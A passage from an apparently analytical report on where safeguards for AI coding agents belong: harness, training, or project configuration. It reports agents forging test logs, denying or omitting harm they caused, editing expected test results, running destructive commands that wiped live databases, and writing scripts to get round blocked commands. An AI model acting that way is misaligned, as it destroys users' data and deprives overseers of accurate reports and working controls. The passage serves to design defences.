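Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, makes a related distinction between kinds of evidence. Under Koch's scheme, a passing unit test can't establish that a person authorised a release, and a review by a language model can't establish that someone independent of the team has checked the work. The agent can't edit the rules or approvals, and the system checks them again just before a change takes effect. Koch has tested this design only on prepared scenarios and doesn't claim that it works better in production.

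The table applies these considerations to the eight recurring safeguards.

| Safeguard | Default | Main place | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executable check | On, once the project has confirmed a safe command | Project configuration, which the harness enforces | The tests, and how often to run them |
| Evidence for completion claims | On | Training, with a record from the harness | How much evidence is enough |
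| An approved plan | On for large or ambiguous tasks | Training to notice ambiguity; harness to hold back edits | Which changes always need a plan |
| Small changes within the request | On | Training | Permission for wider changes |
| A fresh reviewer | Off for routine work | Harness | Which changes are risky, and the budget |
| Limited access and approval | On | Harness and connected services | What access the task requires |
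| Backups and reversal | On for files | Harness for files; the hosting service for databases | Restore tests and how long to keep copies |
| A log of actions | On | Harness | Who reads it, and how long to keep it |

#### Tests and evidence of completion

A vendor can make an agent run tests before it finishes, but only the project's developers know which command to use and whether it is safe. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, running the tests wiped the live data. A sensible default would have the harness look for a test command, ask the developer to confirm it once, and then run it whenever the agent tries to finish. The tool could offer to set this up again after the agent makes a mistake, since Mackay found that people customise when something prompts them.

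The model can skip a 20-minute test suite for a spelling correction, which is a good reason to leave the decision to it. By the rule above, a wait that long is hard to justify for most small changes. A project can get most of the benefit of both approaches by running a quick set of tests after every change and the full suite before merging.

Models need to be trained to report honestly because the harness can verify only part of what an agent claims. It can compare "all tests pass" with the test results, but it can't determine whether "I fixed the date bug" is true for the American supplier's files. The model has to learn to say when it hasn't checked those files.

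The case for the harness is also strong here, because some models in the rebuilt incidents often omitted or denied the harm they had caused, and training had evidently not prevented this. The harness should therefore attach its own record of the commands and their results to every completion report. A required report that the agent writes itself is easier to fake. Alter describes a company whose quality-control group demanded detailed forms, which staff sometimes filled with invalid data to buy time. Agents have forged test logs, so requiring detailed reports from them could also produce false data.

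Research assistants could divide the work the same way. Software can look up every cited work and mark the ones it can't find. It shouldn't delete them automatically, because most of the references that such software flagged in audits were not fabricated. Making sure that a source supports the sentence citing it depends more on training, and the reader still has to check important claims.

#### Plans and the scope of the work

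Keeping a change within the request also depends on training, because a harness can't easily tell which changes the task requires. Suppose the online shop's developer limits the agent to the file that reads customers' dates. The right fix might be to give the American supplier its own function in another file, which the limit would block. The agent could still make the wrong fix, which changes only the permitted file.

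Training can also go too far in this direction. An agent that has learned never to exceed its instructions may leave a necessary change undone or ask about every detail. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. Of their respondents who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66 per cent wanted agents to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

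A vendor could make plan approval standard. Koch notes that Jules, Google's coding agent, presents a plan for approval before it implements anything. For a one-line fix, though, reading the plan may take as long as reading the change. A better default is for the model to judge when a task is unclear and for the harness to then block edits until the user approves a plan. The user should also be able to require a plan for every change to sensitive code, such as payment code, because a request the model judges clear may still be risky.

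#### Separate review

A general AI reviewer is hard to justify as a default for every change. It costs money, it raises false alarms, and models often miss the same errors. Organisations can turn it on for code where an error would be serious.

A narrower review could be worth running every time. The harness can detect when an agent changes the expected result of an existing test, without using another model, and show that line to the developer. In the shop, the developer would see that the expected date in the supplier test had changed from 4 March to 3 April. Some such edits are legitimate, so the harness should show them without blocking them. Flagging every edited test file would be useless, because agents edit test files in most coding tasks that ask for new tests.

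#### Access, backups and logs

Limits on destructive actions belong in the harness because they must hold even when the model misunderstands the situation. Wu and colleagues recommend allowing low-risk actions, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. They also suggest previewing what an action will change. A preview that listed the live database would have given Grigorev a much better chance of noticing what "terraform destroy" was about to delete.

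Training is still useful because nobody can list every dangerous command in advance, and agents have written scripts that do what a blocked command would have done. A model that takes into account why the user wants to keep the data may avoid both the unlisted commands and the workarounds. A training default also requires no setup by the user, whereas Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. Training is therefore a good second layer, but a database account that can't delete anything still protects the data when training fails.

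The right place for backups depends on what the vendor controls. A harness can save a copy of each file before an edit with almost no overhead, so every harness should do this by default. Replit could separate its customers' databases automatically because it hosted them. Anthropic can't do that for a database on AWS, where the cloud provider or the customer has to arrange it. The harness could at least warn users that its checkpoints don't cover the database.

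A log of the agent's actions helps only if someone reads it, so it should be as easy to review as a diff, as Wu and colleagues propose. The harness should keep the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out. Logs may also contain passwords or customers' data, which is a good reason to keep them on the user's machine by default and let organisations decide whether to collect them.

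#### Who sets the level of risk

A vendor can only guess whether a project is a hobby or a hospital's booking system. The user usually knows, but may not be the one harmed by a mistake. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on permissions so that these don't depend on each developer's habits. Where customers or patients could be harmed, the organisation should set minimum safeguards that individual developers can't weaken.

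An organisation can also set the minimum too high. Alter describes a hotel chain that restricted its staff network so tightly that sales and marketing people struggled to email customers, and some secretly used the faster network reserved for guests. If a company blocks its coding agents from doing anything useful, developers may run them on personal laptops, where none of the company's safeguards apply.
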